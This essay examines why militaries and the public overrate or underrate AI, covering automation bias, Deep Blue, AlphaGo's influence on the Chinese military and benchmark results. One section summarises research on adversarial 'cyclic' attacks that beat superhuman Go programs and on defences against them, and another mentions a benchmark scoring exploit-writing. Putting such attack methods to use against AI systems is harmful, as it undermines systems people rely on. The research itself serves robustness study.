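# Belief in Machine Superiority and the Overrating of AI by Militaries and the Public

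## What it means to overrate a machine

To overrate a machine is to believe that it performs better at a task than it does. The mistake is older than artificial intelligence (AI), and people have made it with autopilots and ships' navigation systems. It matters more now that doctors, office workers and armed forces take advice from AI. It often grows out of belief in machine superiority, the broader conviction that machines judge or perform better than people, whether or not there is evidence about the particular task. People also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that would have done better than they did.

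*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on automatic systems, gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted their autopilot and left it in control while it crashed the aircraft. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and so lost their potential benefits.

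A claim that someone overrates a system must specify the task and the conditions, because the system's performance can vary greatly with either. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that measure how efficiently an AI system picks up new skills. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), that score came with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the benchmark's standard harness, the model scored 62.7%, so a person who expects 99.9% under those conditions overrates it by about 37 points.

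Changing the test material can affect a score even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have encountered those vulnerabilities before, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. The newer tasks may also be harder, but either way the perfect score is a poor guide to how the model handles new vulnerabilities.

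### Belief, trust and reliance

In everyday speech, people use "trust" to mean at least three things: believing that a system is accurate, feeling able to depend on it, and doing what it recommends. Lee and See separate these with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They class reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, which they define as the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

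People's opinion of a machine is only loosely linked to whether they use it. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, whatever they think of the machine. A junior analyst may even follow software that they privately think is poor because a supervisor expects it.

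Researchers draw these distinctions differently. In *Trusted Partners*, a study of the US military's plans to pair soldiers with intelligent machines, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) define trust as a human's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its tasks. That is close to what Lee and See would call a belief. Konaev and colleagues also point out that some studies measure trust with questionnaires, some with brain activity, and some by whether people take the system's advice, which is a measure of reliance. So a finding that soldiers "trusted" a machine may mean only that they did what it recommended, whether or not they thought it was better than they were.

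Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also say that trust should have good resolution, meaning that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust, and functional specificity, meaning that the person distinguishes between the system's functions and modes. A pilot who trusts an autopilot the right amount on average might still go wrong by trusting it equally in every mode.

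### Errors in both directions

Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two forms, which researchers usually call errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, like a driver who turns into a one-way street because the navigation system recommends it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did.

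People can show automation bias without having a high opinion of the machine. Bengio and colleagues write that people follow incorrect advice either because they overlook signs that something is wrong or because they regard the system as superior to their own judgment. Only the second reason involves belief in machine superiority. A tired operator who has stopped looking at the instruments may have no view about whether the machine's judgment is better. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can lead even otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

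Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. An operator is right to ignore a controller whose advice is worse than their own judgment, and doing so is not algorithm aversion.

Which of these errors can occur depends partly on the person's job. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, which a person may accept or reject. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action before the system takes it. The typical danger then is an error of commission, in which the person approves a bad recommendation. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Errors of omission matter more there, because the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. A human is out of the loop when nobody supervises the individual actions once the system is running. An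 autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

### The arithmetic of reliance

Simple arithmetic shows when a wrong belief about a machine does damage. Consider a task with two options, such as deciding whether a parcel contains a prohibited item. A screener working alone is right with probability *h*, and the machine is right with probability *m*. The screener does not know *m* but believes it is *b*, and overrates the machine if *b* is greater than *m*. Suppose the screener knows *h*, and always accepts the machine's answer if *b* is greater than *h* and always ignores it otherwise.

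A screener who defers has accuracy *m* instead of *h*, so deferring changes accuracy by *m* − *h*. The belief *b* determines whether the screener defers but does not affect the size of that change. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | *h* | *b* | *m* | Screener's choice | Right answers in 1,000 | Effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates a worse machine | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Defers | 700 | 100 lost |
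| Defers to a better machine | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | Defers | 920 | 120 gained |
| Underrates a better machine | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.92 | Works alone | 800 | 120 forgone |
| Overrates a better machine | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.92 | Defers | 920 | 120 gained |

In the first two rows, the screener has the same belief and does the same thing, and only the machine differs. The third row shows algorithm aversion, which with these numbers causes a slightly larger loss than the overrating in the first row. In the fourth row, the screener overrates the machine by seven points but loses nothing by deferring. Under this rule, overrating lowers accuracy only when *h* lies between *m* and *b*, because the screener then defers to a machine that is less accurate than they are. Underrating lowers accuracy only when *h* lies between *b* and *m*. An overestimate that does no harm at first can still do harm later, for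 instance if it leads an employer to drop a check that would have caught some of the remaining 80 errors.

People can also misjudge themselves. Suppose a screener has an *h* of 0.80 but thinks it is 0.65, and correctly rates the machine at 0.70. The screener will defer to the machine and get 100 fewer answers right in every 1,000, without having overrated it.

The rule is cruder than what most people do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual experiment, in which a "judge" receives recommendations from an "advisor" and can accept some and reject others. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) accordingly defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

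Suppose the screener in the first row looks at each case separately, and the screener and the machine make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 parcels, both are right about 560 and both are wrong about 60. They disagree about the other 380. Since there are only two options, one of them must be right each time, the screener in 240 cases and the machine in 140. A screener who always chose the right side in a disagreement would get 940 parcels right, compared with 800 alone, even though the machine is less accurate than the screener. A screener who tossed a coin for each parcel to decide whether to follow the machine would get 750 right.

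*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows an AI's recommendation, and separately measures what the person loses by failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. It argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions.

In the second row of the table, where mistakes are independent, a screener who always defers accepts 80 wrong answers, 64 of which the screener would have got right alone. Deferring also corrects 184 of the screener's own mistakes, so a screener who cannot tell the two groups apart has no better policy, even though the 64 errors look like a good deal of over-reliance when judged case by case. Counting the times people accepted a machine's wrong answers therefore cannot show, without *h* and *m*, that they relied on it too much.

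If the human in the loop approves every recommendation, accuracy is *m*, the same as with nobody there. The person improves the result only by rejecting recommendations and being right in more than half of those rejections. This arithmetic treats every mistake as equally serious, although missing a bomb is plainly worse than making a needless search. It also assumes that people and machines make mistakes independently, when both may find the same cases hard. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help.

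### When the machine really is better

As of late 2026, machines are better than people at a growing list of tasks, so belief in machine superiority is not in itself a mistake. The third row of the table describes someone who refuses to believe it about those tasks.

The clearest case is mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of original problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the problems typically take a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and sometimes several days. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected twelve of the original problems and removed seven, leaving 43. In September, the QbitAI journalist henry reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Astra has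 also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

Well-informed people had underrated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. henry recalls that Epoch AI once wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which experts gave even odds that AI would reach 75% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. Seven months later, a model had solved nearly all of the research-level ones.

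The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, systems that carry out a whole job by themselves, on real paid freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects in 23 fields, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists architecture, animation, audio and data analysis among them. Human evaluators compare each result with one that a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026.

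The FrontierMath percentage counts correct answers, while the Remote Labor Index percentage is based on comparisons with a professional's work, and a second professional of equal skill would presumably not score 100% either. Still, there is a large gap even when the same model takes both tests. Anthropic's table gives GPT-6 Astra 20.8% on the freelance projects. A manager who read about the mathematics result and expected professional-standard work on nearly every project would have been disappointed about four times in five.

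Even within mathematics, a model's score on one test can be a poor guide to its results on another. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and required each model to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra resolved two, far fewer than one would have predicted from its near-perfect Tier 4 score. Nobody else had solved the conjectures, so the result does not place Astra below human mathematicians.

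People who are good at a hard task can usually do easier ones too. Somebody who can do research in algebraic geometry can almost certainly count the chairs in a photograph. Bengio and colleagues describe AI performance as "jagged" because this kind of inference fails for AI. They reported that leading systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image. Even the ranking of models can change with the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026), Jaeho Lee found that Astra scored higher than the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but lower on the index for software engineering.

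An estimate of *m* therefore has to come from recent results on the task itself. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the freelance test in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anyone still relying on that figure thirteen months later was underrating the best agent by almost 39 points.

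## Why people credit machines with superior intelligence

Most people never see recent results on the task they want a machine to do, so they guess its ability from other things, such as the fact that it is a machine, the way it talks, or how well it did a different task. Some of these shortcuts are often right, and several can lead people to underrate a machine as well as overrate it.

### The machine heuristic

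The simplest mental shortcut is what the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine is objective and accurate because it is a machine. Any sign that a machine did the work can trigger it, even in someone who knows nothing about the particular system. A person who hears that software ranked job applicants may assume that the ranking is free of favouritism, without asking what data the software learned from.

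*Machine heuristic* (2024) describes a seven-item questionnaire that measures how strongly a person holds this view. In the first of its three studies, 270 people answered open-ended questions. The researchers used the answers to write items, gave them to 448 people to see which ones went together, and checked the pattern on another 411. They also identified six groups of words that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

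"Rigid" and "superfluous" do not sound admiring. A person can believe, perhaps correctly, that a machine applies its rules evenly but will handle an unusual case badly. A high score on the scale also does not show that a person overrates any particular system. For example, someone who assumes that a modern chess program will beat any human player is using the heuristic and is correct.

People rely on the shortcut less when a task seems to depend on feelings or taste. They are about as willing to take financial advice from a computer as from a person, but they much prefer a person's advice on dating. They seem to consider whether the question has an objective answer, which is sensible but can mislead them. A credit score, for example, seems objective, but somebody had to decide which records to use and what would count as a default.

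### Expecting perfection

The perfect automation schema is the stronger belief that automation almost never errs. People who hold it lose trust sharply once automation does err. Dzindolet and colleagues developed the idea in the early 2000s, from experiments in which people searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid. The reasoning is that people expect a human adviser to make occasional mistakes but take a machine's mistake as a sign that it is broken.

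If the theory is right, the second half of the schema may do more harm than the first. Screeners lose nothing by deferring to a machine that is better than they are, even if they overrate it. But a screener who sees it make a glaring mistake and goes back to working alone loses all the correct answers it would have added.

The schema has been hard to measure. Merritt, Unnerstall, Lee and Huber wrote a questionnaire with one part for high expectations and another for all-or-none thinking, the tendency to dismiss a system once it fails. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, some of them at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, point out that this questionnaire has poor internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to items intended to measure the same thing do not agree well. They wrote a more reliable version, which was about as good as the old one at predicting whether people found a system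 trustworthy, intended to rely on it and endorsed its use.

The two parts of the schema, high expectations and all-or-none thinking, may not belong together. Other researchers ran two studies with a human-robot simulator and a third that asked F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the aircraft when it is about to fly into the ground. In all three studies, people with high expectations of automation trusted the machine more, but all-or-none thinking had no such link with trust. According to Gibson and colleagues, Merritt's team had already discussed whether all-or-none thinking is the core of the schema and whether high expectations are closer to a general readiness to trust machines. If so, the pilot study mainly found that people who are inclined to trust machines trusted this one. Their trust may also have been justified, since a system with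 a single narrow job can be extremely good at it.

Rieger and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, found evidence against both halves of the theory. They gave people advice on a simulated X-ray task and told them that it came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice, and they forgave the AI's failures about as readily as the humans'. People may well expect a machine to outperform an untrained person without expecting it to outperform a radiologist, so any claim that they think machines are "better than humans" depends on which humans are meant.

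### Seeing a mind in the machine

When a machine holds a conversation, people may instead infer that somebody is there who understands. The classic case is ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. The program had no information about what words meant. It looked for keywords in the sentence a person typed, applied a rule to rearrange the words, and returned the result, often as a question.

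Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes Weizenbaum's 1966 remark that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. *Weizenbaum's secretary* reproduces his best-known story as he told it in 1967. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that she was talking to a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he had concluded that even a very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

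Her request is weak evidence for that. The secretary may just not have wanted her employer to read what she was typing, as people want privacy when they write in a diary. Nothing in the story suggests that she thought ELIZA was clever or would have followed its advice. People who mistook ELIZA for a human were not crediting a machine with superior judgment, because they did not think it was a machine.

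Later researchers have studied when people see human qualities in things. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, applies a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues to soldiers who work with AI. According to the theory, people know far more about humans than about other agents, so they explain other agents in human terms. They do so more when they badly need to understand or predict what the agent will do, and when they lack company. A soldier at an isolated post whose life depends on an opaque machine would meet all of these conditions. Johnson says much of the discussion is conceptual and speculative because few unclassified studies of soldiers exist.

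Designers also give machines human features on purpose, to help people accept and cooperate with them. *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (Johnson, 2024) cites research in which people found human-like digital assistants and avatars more intelligent and credible than others. This is closer to overrating than anything in the ELIZA stories, because a face or a friendly voice can raise people's opinion of an assistant's intelligence without making its answers more accurate.

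Still, a human-like machine need not seem infallible, because people know that humans make mistakes. A human manner makes a system credible because it resembles a person, even though the machine heuristic makes it credible for being unlike one. The two could have opposite effects on whether people double-check a machine's calculation.

### Generalising from one skill to another

People judge each other's abilities from small samples, and they assume that some skills go together while others, such as fluent Japanese and good cooking, do not. AI performance is too uneven across tasks for people to judge it well this way.

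*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how this can make a better model less useful. Imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic. The same user sees the second model handle harder material and gives it all three kinds of question. If each kind makes up a third of the total, the first model correctly answers every question it is given and the second only 67%, even though the second can answer every question the first can.

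To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgments and did not name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

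For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A model of human judgment that the researchers trained on the survey data predicted that a correct answer about a television sitcom would barely affect what people expected in arithmetic. This counts against the idea that one good answer persuades people that a machine can do anything, but a single exam answer is a much weaker stimulus than a famous victory such as AlphaGo's at Go.

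Where people did generalise, some of their inferences were wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. The same model kept track of which footballer was playing in which position after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical problem. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, but misjudged which of two simple actions was clearly wrong.

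Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. Write *b* for a person's belief that an answer will be right, and let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each prediction scores

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where α is the weight on wrong answers. For somebody who loses α times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, using the model is worthwhile only if *b* is greater than α(1 − *b*), or in other words if *b* is greater than α/(1 + α). With α = 1 that threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%. The researchers rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more accurate expectations. The table gives three of the eight models from Vafa and colleagues.

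| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold but worst at 99%, behind Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

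The figures support a more modest conclusion, which is that people could not tell which questions any of the eight models would fail. The score in the last column weights wrong answers so heavily that it almost entirely measures how much people would have doubted them. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, people would on average have given the model a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions that it got wrong. The gap between the two models is only about one point, and it depends on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on the trained model's estimate of what people would believe. All eight models are now old, and the survey needs repeating with current ones.

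The survey also suggests that people may underrate AI after seeing it make a mistake. According to the trained model, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing somebody's expectations about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. A mistake on an easy question could lower expectations for a much harder one, whereas success on the easy question made little difference. This reasoning works well for people, since somebody who cannot name the colour of the sky will probably not do well in chemistry, but it works less well for AI.

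### Opacity, fluency and magic

Users usually cannot see how an AI system reached its answer. Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford (2020) coined the phrase "enchanted determinism" for describing deep learning, the method behind most current AI, as both magical and precise. On this view, nobody can explain how the system works, yet its predictions are accurate. The lack of an explanation then starts to look like a sign of depth, and users cannot check the reasoning for weak steps.

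Fluent writing can also lead people to credit a machine with superior intelligence. A clear and confident memo on tax law used to be fair evidence that its author knew some tax law, because it is difficult to write one otherwise. Language models have made this evidence unreliable, since they can write just as smoothly when the content is wrong. A tax lawyer may spot the error, but the client who most needs the memo has little except the prose to judge it by.

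Opacity can also count against a machine. The British Psychological Society reports that some researchers think people hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than they hold each other. Human experts cannot fully explain their decisions either, but people wrongly believe they understand those decisions. People don't demand that a highly successful professional justify every decision, and the researchers argue that a good record should reassure people about an algorithm in the same way. So people's view of an opaque system may depend on what they have seen it do, with its hidden workings seeming profound after a success and suspicious after a failure.

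Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, because it was more likely to seem magical to them and fill them with awe. A higher opinion of AI's capability did not explain their willingness, so they may want to use AI without overrating it. Horowitz and Kahn found in an experiment on national security decisions that reliance on AI does not necessarily fall steadily as people learn more about it.

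### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM. People often say that he mistook a software bug for genius. That story is partly well documented and partly guesswork, and another game in the match is a better-documented example of overrating the machine.

Kasparov had credited Deep Blue with intelligence once before. He lost the first game of an earlier match, in 1996, after the computer gave up a pawn for no obvious gain. In an essay quoted in TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?*, he called the move "extremely human" and wrote that he could sense "a new kind of intelligence across the table". He later learned that Deep Blue had simply calculated far enough ahead to determine that the sacrifice would work. This restored his confidence, and he won the match.

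Near the end of the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue was losing. On its 44th turn it made a strange rook move that ended the game almost at once. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that a bug had made the computer switch at the last second from a move that would have prolonged the game. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu gives the same explanation in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. In passages that a forum member quotes in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hsu adds that the same bug had made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn for nothing in a training game, and that a team member fixed it that night.

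Kasparov's interpretation of the move is much less certain. The popular version comes from *The Signal and the Noise*, by the statistician Nate Silver. In Silver's account, as summarised in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017), Kasparov took the move as a sign that Deep Blue could see a checkmate twenty or more moves away, and this impression affected his play for the rest of the match. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. He suspects Kasparov came to overestimate the machine, but told Foo he did not know whether this was true.

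Kasparov denies it. Through an aide he told Foo that the idea was ridiculous, and in his book, *Deep Thinking*, he says he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable thing computers do when they are losing. *Man vs Machine*, on his website, repeats the "superior intelligence" story but cites Silver for it, so it is not independent evidence. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account from the time by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, describes the first game in some detail and does not mention the rook move. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, leaves readers to judge Silver's claim, although he had been on Kasparov's team. Kasparov has an interest in denying that a bug unnerved him, but nobody has produced a statement from the time that contradicts him.

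The story has also changed as people have retold it. TIME suggests that a glitch may have produced the surprising move that upset Kasparov in the second game. Hsu says the bug occurred in the first game and the team fixed it before the second.

The chess programmer Robert Hyatt did make the inference that Silver attributes to Kasparov. In the forum discussion, Hyatt at first refused to believe in the bug. Another member recalls that he had suggested the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could find, which would have meant that it had searched extremely deeply. Hyatt accepted the bug once he saw Hsu's account, though he still regarded its supposed effect on Kasparov as speculation. Even an expert on chess programs could mistake a random move for the result of a deep search if he assumed that the program was working properly.

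The evidence about the second game is much better because it includes Kasparov's own description. He had expected Deep Blue to go after pawns with its queen, as computers usually did, but it played a quiet bishop move that ended his chances of a counterattack. Eight moves later he resigned. The next day his team told him that he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other player cannot escape. A chess column in The Independent set out the drawing line during the match, and a 1997 analysis by the grandmaster John Nunn, reprinted by Friedel, also ends in a draw.

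In passages from *Deep Thinking* that Leto copied out in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, Kasparov explains why he did not look for the sequence of checks that would have saved him. If computers were good at anything, he writes, it was seeing long sequences of checks. After such a powerful game, it was "inconceivable" to him that Deep Blue would have allowed one that saved him. He is sure he would never have resigned in that position against a human. His aide, Mig Greengard, told Foo that a player facing a person thinks the opponent may have miscalculated and gives it a try, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt".

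Kasparov had good reason to think highly of Deep Blue. Computers were better than people at forcing sequences, and Deep Blue had just outplayed him. But Schaeffer and Plaat explain that this sequence ran slightly beyond the number of moves the machine could search. Kasparov treated the machine's general strength as proof about one position that he could have checked himself.

Kasparov also underrated Deep Blue in the same game. He thought the bishop move was beyond any computer, and after the third game he suggested that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue. A week after the match he praised its "very human sense of danger". Schaeffer and Plaat attribute the move to a longer search. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on it instead of the usual three, and found that the tempting queen move would give Kasparov good play in return for the pawns he would lose. The computer's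 log, which Hyatt posted, shows that the queen move ranked first until the search went one level deeper.

Twenty years later Kasparov apologised to the Deep Blue team. He writes that ordinary chess programs could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves within five years. The program on his laptop finds the famous bishop move in less than ten seconds and rates it as barely better than the one he had expected. He had been too impressed by the move and too sure that a computer could not have found it.

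Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. If the second game had been a draw and the other results had stayed the same, the score would have been 3–3. But Kasparov says losing the second game damaged his concentration, so the later games might have gone differently too. IBM had kept the new machine's games secret, and he had seen none of them before the match. He writes that if he had seen it make even one move like that, he would have played and reacted completely differently.

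## How demonstrations and accuracy figures build a reputation

Unlike Kasparov, who played Deep Blue himself, most people, including most generals, know an AI system only through a contest they heard about or an accuracy figure someone quoted to them. These results are usually genuine, but they mislead when people repeat them without the test conditions, because they then seem to apply to tasks on which nobody has tried the system.

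### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Go has so many possible positions that it had long been a grand challenge for AI. AlphaGo learned from the games of human experts and then by playing against itself.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) soon treated the AlphaGo match as evidence about war. In *AlphaGo and Beyond*, the analyst Elsa Kania (2017) writes that the PLA normally draws lessons from other countries' wars, but that this time a game had influenced its thinking about AI. The PLA held high-level seminars and symposiums on the match, and its strategists took the result as decisive proof that AI could play an integral part in command decisions.

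*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) quotes a Chinese commentary that compares Go to war, with the board as the battlefield and the player as the commander. But both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and anyone can determine the winner by counting. A computer can also simulate Go perfectly, so AlphaGo could learn by playing itself. A commander doesn't know where many of the enemy's units are, and no simulator reproduces a war well enough to train a program this way.

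Large expectations followed. According to Kania, the Joint Staff Department of China's Central Military Commission called on the PLA to use AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. Some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", when fighting would become too fast for humans to follow. Humans would then have to supervise the machines' decisions ("on the loop") instead of taking part in each one ("in the loop").

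It is hard to say how much of this came from AlphaGo, because PLA researchers were also following American plans for military AI and had studied Deep Green, a US project of the 2000s to help commanders predict the results of their decisions. The PLA lacks combat experience and relies heavily on simulation and war games. Its commanders tend to centralise decisions and distrust subordinates, and Kania suggests that AI may appeal to them as a way to bypass those subordinates. AlphaGo may mostly have been a good argument for people who already wanted military AI. National rivalry also mattered. The Hoover Institution attributes China's strong state support for AI partly to worry about the "perceived superiority" of Western AI after the match.

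Kania relied on published writings, and she warns that the PLA's leaders do not necessarily agree with each other. She describes a recurring and "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" for AI, but also Chinese warnings that AI is not "all powerful". *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines the technological obstacles that Chinese writers see. So there is good evidence that Chinese military theorists used a board game to argue about command, but much weaker evidence that the game led the PLA as a whole to overrate AI.

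Something similar then happened to Kania's own work in the West. Shephard Media wrote in *China's AI revolution threatens US* that her report had raised the alarm about an AI superpower that "could effectively destroy the American military by 2030". In the report's summary, 2030 is the year by which China aims to be the world's "premier innovation center" in AI.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

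Even within Go, beating the best humans was weaker evidence of a program's ability than it seemed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human player. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from the attacker's own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo without becoming good at Go in general.

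KataGo beats professional Go players, but an adversarial program that loses to human amateurs won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program uses a cyclic attack, in which it lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late to save the stones.

People can learn the trick too. *Human games* records matches in which Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, used it without a computer's help and beat a leading Go program on a public server in 14 of 15 games. KataGo still lost 72% of its games when given extra time to examine ten million positions per move.

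The attack was hard to find. The researchers could consult KataGo's neural network on any position, and they used up to 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training had taken. An ordinary opponent might never find it by chance. But an enemy in a war has a strong reason to search for such a weakness, and may capture or copy the system to do so.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun the first, which added ring-shaped positions to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to resist them. For the third, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind most language models. The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had already encountered.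 The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program. These are the results when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on known ring-shaped positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched little, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. Attackers could still beat all three programs, mostly with variations on the ring, which a human learns to avoid after one explanation.

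According to KataGo's training site, the main version switched to transformer networks in August 2026. Nobody seems to have published an attack on these yet, but the earlier transformer had the same weakness, so the switch is not a good reason to assume the weakness is gone.

Go experts have also overestimated KataGo's lead in normal play. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, which gave him two extra stones at the start. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had thought that even one win would be a success, and some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two, and IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes his view that winning an even game is currently impossible. PC Gamer's headline,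 *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, so someone who read only the headline would underrate the machine.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon research agency, held the AlphaDogfight trials to explore whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. Eight teams took part. In the final, on 20 August 2020, software from Heron Systems, a small company, fought five simulated duels against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger". The software won all five, and the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Banger never fired a shot.

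C4ISRNET's *AI algorithm defeats human fighter pilot in simulated dogfight* (2020) points out that the software had perfect information. In effect, it always knew where the other aircraft was and what it was doing, which never happens in real combat. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with a joystick. Researchers at GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute which entered another team, noted that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality. Each duel was one against one, with guns only.

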